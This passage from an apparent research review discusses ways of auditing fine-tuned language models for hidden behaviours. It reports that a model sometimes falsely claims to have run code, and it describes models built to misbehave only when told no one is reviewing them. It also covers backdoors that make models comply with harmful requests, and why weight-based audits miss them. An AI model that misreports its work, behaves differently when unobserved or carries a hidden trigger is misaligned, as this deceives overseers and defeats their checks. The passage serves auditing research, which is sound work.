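Their explanation is that learning a general tendency to misbehave takes less capacity than learning the narrow habit of writing insecure code. On this account, an adapter with few directions learns the general tendency, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow habit. This is not a general rule about LoRA, since full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made more than 20% of replies misaligned. The study covers one family of models, some results come from a single training run, and the two methods used different learning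 rates. Even so, it shows that the size of an update can't be treated as a measure of its risk.

A small update can have a large effect when it draws on something the frozen weights already do, as with the thin wrappers in the letter-counting experiments. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turn this into an auditing method. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a random fraction $p$ of the weights change. The measure is

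$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score with a fraction } p \text{ trainable}}{\text{behaviour score with everything trainable}}$$

A high value at a small $p$ suggests that the model already had the behaviour and needed only a push.

Researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their replies. Ten standard attacks couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls. When only 5% of the weights were trainable, all five learned their own hidden behaviour faster than their controls. The method also worked on an unmodified model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of an adapter trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Training the whole adapter removed the difference.

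The auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance and supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses something. But their results show how a frozen part can hold most of a behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning. In that case, even a perfect description of the trained part would leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

### What a known location leaves open

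An auditor can know where an update is without knowing what it does. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, while its control always refused them. In the LoRA versions, the method for reading weight differences ranked words about refusal as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. It correctly showed that training had affected refusal, but not that the backdoored model had learned to comply. Similarly, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) warns that comparing a base model with its chat version can't show whether a developer installed a behaviour on purpose.

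Knowing where the skill is also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing else. The trained part contains whatever reduced the loss, including things the developer never noticed in the data. To rule out a hidden behaviour, the auditor would have to know how the model responds to every possible input, and confinement doesn't reduce the number of inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

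The weights can at least suggest where to look, because some inputs get no response from an adapter, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes for image generators. For a single matrix, the response to an input $x$ satisfies

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert \le \sigma_1 \lVert P x \rVert$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the update's strongest piece and $Px$ is the part of the input that lies along its input directions. An auditor could start with the inputs for which the right-hand side is largest.

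Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a related search, ranking every token by how well it matched the inputs the changed matrices had learned to respond to. The search ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. The trigger ranked just as high for the harmless controls, so the auditor would still have to try each candidate on the model. Prompting remains important in any case. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, an automated auditor benefited most from tools that used other models to write varied prompts.

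None of these studies directly tests whether confinement makes auditing easier. Zhong and Raghunathan's LoRA and fully fine-tuned models came from different sources, and their monitor caught nearly everything in both groups. Goel and colleagues' interpreter did worse on one fully fine-tuned model, but the interpreter had been trained only on rank-1 adapters. Petrowitsch and colleagues come closest, since they trained the harmful-compliance backdoor with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data. But the learning rates and numbers of passes through the data differed, and the LoRA backdoor was weaker. When triggered, the LoRA model complied with 73% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the fully fine-tuned model. The weight difference distinguished the backdoored model from its control slightly better with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, which is the opposite of what one would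 expect if confinement helped.

The benefit to an auditor is mostly inferred from there being fewer changed weights to examine. To test it directly, researchers could train the same behaviour with and without freezing part of the network, make sure both models show it equally strongly, and give both to auditors who don't know what to look for.
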